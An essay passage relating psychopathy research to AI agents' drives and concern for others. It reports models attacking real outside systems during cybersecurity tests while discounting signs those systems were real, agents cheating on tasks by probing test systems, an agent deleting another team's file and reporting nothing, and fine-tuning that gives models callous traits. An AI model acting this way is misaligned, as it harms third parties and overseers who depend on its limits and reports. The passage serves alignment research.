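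Another of their games is relevant to the idea of making an agent safe by letting its rewards level off. The model had 10 units to divide between two goals at each step, and each unit added less reward as that goal's total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first goal from step 11 onward. By the last step, the same 10 units would have added nearly seven times as much reward on the neglected goal. Telling the models to balance the goals helped but didn't solve the problem. But the models were only given a description of these rewards, not trained on them, so the result doesn't show what an agent trained on leveling-off rewards would do.

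Both goals in the games were the model's own, so the games don't test whether it cares about others. The models are also much less capable than current ones, and the published runs are examples of failure that don't measure how often it happens.

### A callous character from a questionnaire

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to give language models psychopathic traits directly. The dark triad consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. They first gave 318 people questionnaires, gambling games, moral dilemmas and a lying task, and identified "affective dissonance", such as feeling joy at another person's pain, as the main empathy problem connecting the three traits. They then fine-tuned language models on items from personality questionnaires. Training on as few as 36 items shifted the models' behavior toward that of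 people with these traits, including on material that wasn't in the training.

In the human half of the study, the central problem is neither weak concern for others nor a strong general appetite. Someone who enjoys another person's pain has a negative c. This would be true of the prisoners in Decety's study if their striatal response really reflected pleasure.

The models can't help to explain why people are callous. A model trained to agree with a questionnaire's statements about both indifference and thrill-seeking will act out both. It imitates callous people as an actor might, so its behavior doesn't show whether real psychopaths crave rewards. But the study shows how little training it takes to bring out such a character in a model whose earlier training text described thousands of them.

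### Agents that explained away the evidence

The best candidates for approach dominance in artificial agents come from real incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and biased in how they interpreted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

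To find out what would have stopped the models, the researchers restarted them from points partway through three of the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them. The results differed between models:

- Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the signs of reality became clearer, even though it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
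- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the test covered it. It attacked much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorized this.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself after working out that the systems were real. In most of the reruns, however, it kept going.

Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system. The model was therefore able to notice this, but was worse at doing so while pursuing a goal. This resembles the pattern in Joseph Newman's response modulation theory, in which psychopathic people overlook signs that they should stop once they are pursuing a goal. It also fits an approach drive that distorts judgment.

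Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that something in it counted against the attack, though this may not have been concern for the victims. A model that follows rules about authorization would also stop, as Opus 4.7's response to the hints suggests, and in the formula such rules are closer to p than to c. Mythos 5's reasoning also included several statements that its next step would work whether the target was real or simulated, which sounds more like indifference than concern.

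In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning, but the training could have worked by weakening the drive to finish the task, strengthening concern for others, or making the models better at evaluating evidence.

### What cheating rates can reveal

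Incidents like these are rare, so researchers can get more data by studying how agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates vary widely even between models from the same developer.

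*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and reported nothing, which resembles the theft from the friend on a smaller scale. The agent may have pursued its task too hard, given the other team's needs no weight, or failed to check whose file it was. A cheating rate can't distinguish these possibilities, just as a criminal record can't for a person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has found cheating in its own tests, warns that the label "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

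*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs without a warning and in 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure. Since the tasks were the same, stronger restraint was enough to prevent most of the cheating. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system, as one would expect if the rules did not weaken the models' drive to pass.

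These experiments varied the threat of failure and the clarity of the rules, which correspond to fear of punishment. Looking up an answer didn't obviously harm anyone, so the results don't show whether a model would hold back for another person's sake.

### Why imitation limits the comparison

Language models are poor models of brain-like AGI because they get much of their social behavior from imitating people. A language model can be polite, apologize and refuse to hurt anyone because people in its training data behaved that way, even if none of its rewards depend on someone else's welfare. A brain-like AGI, as Byrnes describes it, would need its programmers to supply such rewards.

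If a language model is considerate, that doesn't mean a brain-like AGI would be. If a few dozen questionnaire items or some poisoned recipes make a language model malicious, the cause may be the many human characters it has learned to imitate. A system that had never learned to imitate people might have no such characters to switch between. But as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, their models' behavior may depend more on reward and less on imitation, which would make the models more comparable to a brain-like AGI.

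### Varying the two weights separately

A cleaner test would use agents whose motives the researchers set. They could give an agent separate weights for its own reward and somebody else's, vary one weight at a time, and see whether a strong drive and weak caring lead to different behavior.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, have done this in a simple simulation. Two agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent valued an outcome as

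w(self) × own points + w(other) × partner's points

As long as both weights were positive, the agent's preferences depended only on the share of the total weight that went to the partner:

λ = w(other) / (w(self) + w(other))

An agent with weights of 3 and 1 has a λ of 0.25, and so does an agent with weights of 1 and 1/3. The first has three times the ordinary drive and the second has a third of the ordinary caring. Both prefer the same actions, but the first chooses them more consistently. When Albarracin and colleagues multiplied both weights by the same number, the games were exactly the same as when they kept the original weights and made the agents' choices more precise by that factor. As in the rent-money example, choices of this kind therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts of psychopathy.

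It did distinguish caring about a partner from understanding one. Agents that learned to predict their partners but gave no weight to their partners' points never settled into cooperation, and both defected in 96% of rounds. With the same ability to predict and a λ of 0.6, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. But against a partner with no concern for others, the caring agent kept cooperating and lost out by about 5 points a round. The game did not distinguish spite from selfishness, because agents that valued their partner's losses defected almost exactly as often as purely selfish ones.

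To tell a strong drive from weak caring, researchers would have to add a penalty that neither weight multiplies, such as the effort in Lockwood's task. If winning 10 points for someone else took effort that counted as 6, the agent with weights of 3 and 1 would help, but the agent with weights of 1 and 1/3 would not. Both would still exploit a partner for a large enough gain.

The simulated agents also had fixed weights, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn its motives from reward. No published study appears to have varied the two weights independently in agents that learn this way. Researchers could train copies of an agent with different combinations of task reward and social reward, then test them on new choices that earn no further reward. If a larger task reward only outweighs concern for others, copies trained with it should exploit a partner more often but help as much as other copies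 when there is nothing to gain. If they also stop helping, the stronger drive has damaged their concern during training. The spread of misbehavior from reward hacking suggests that this might happen.
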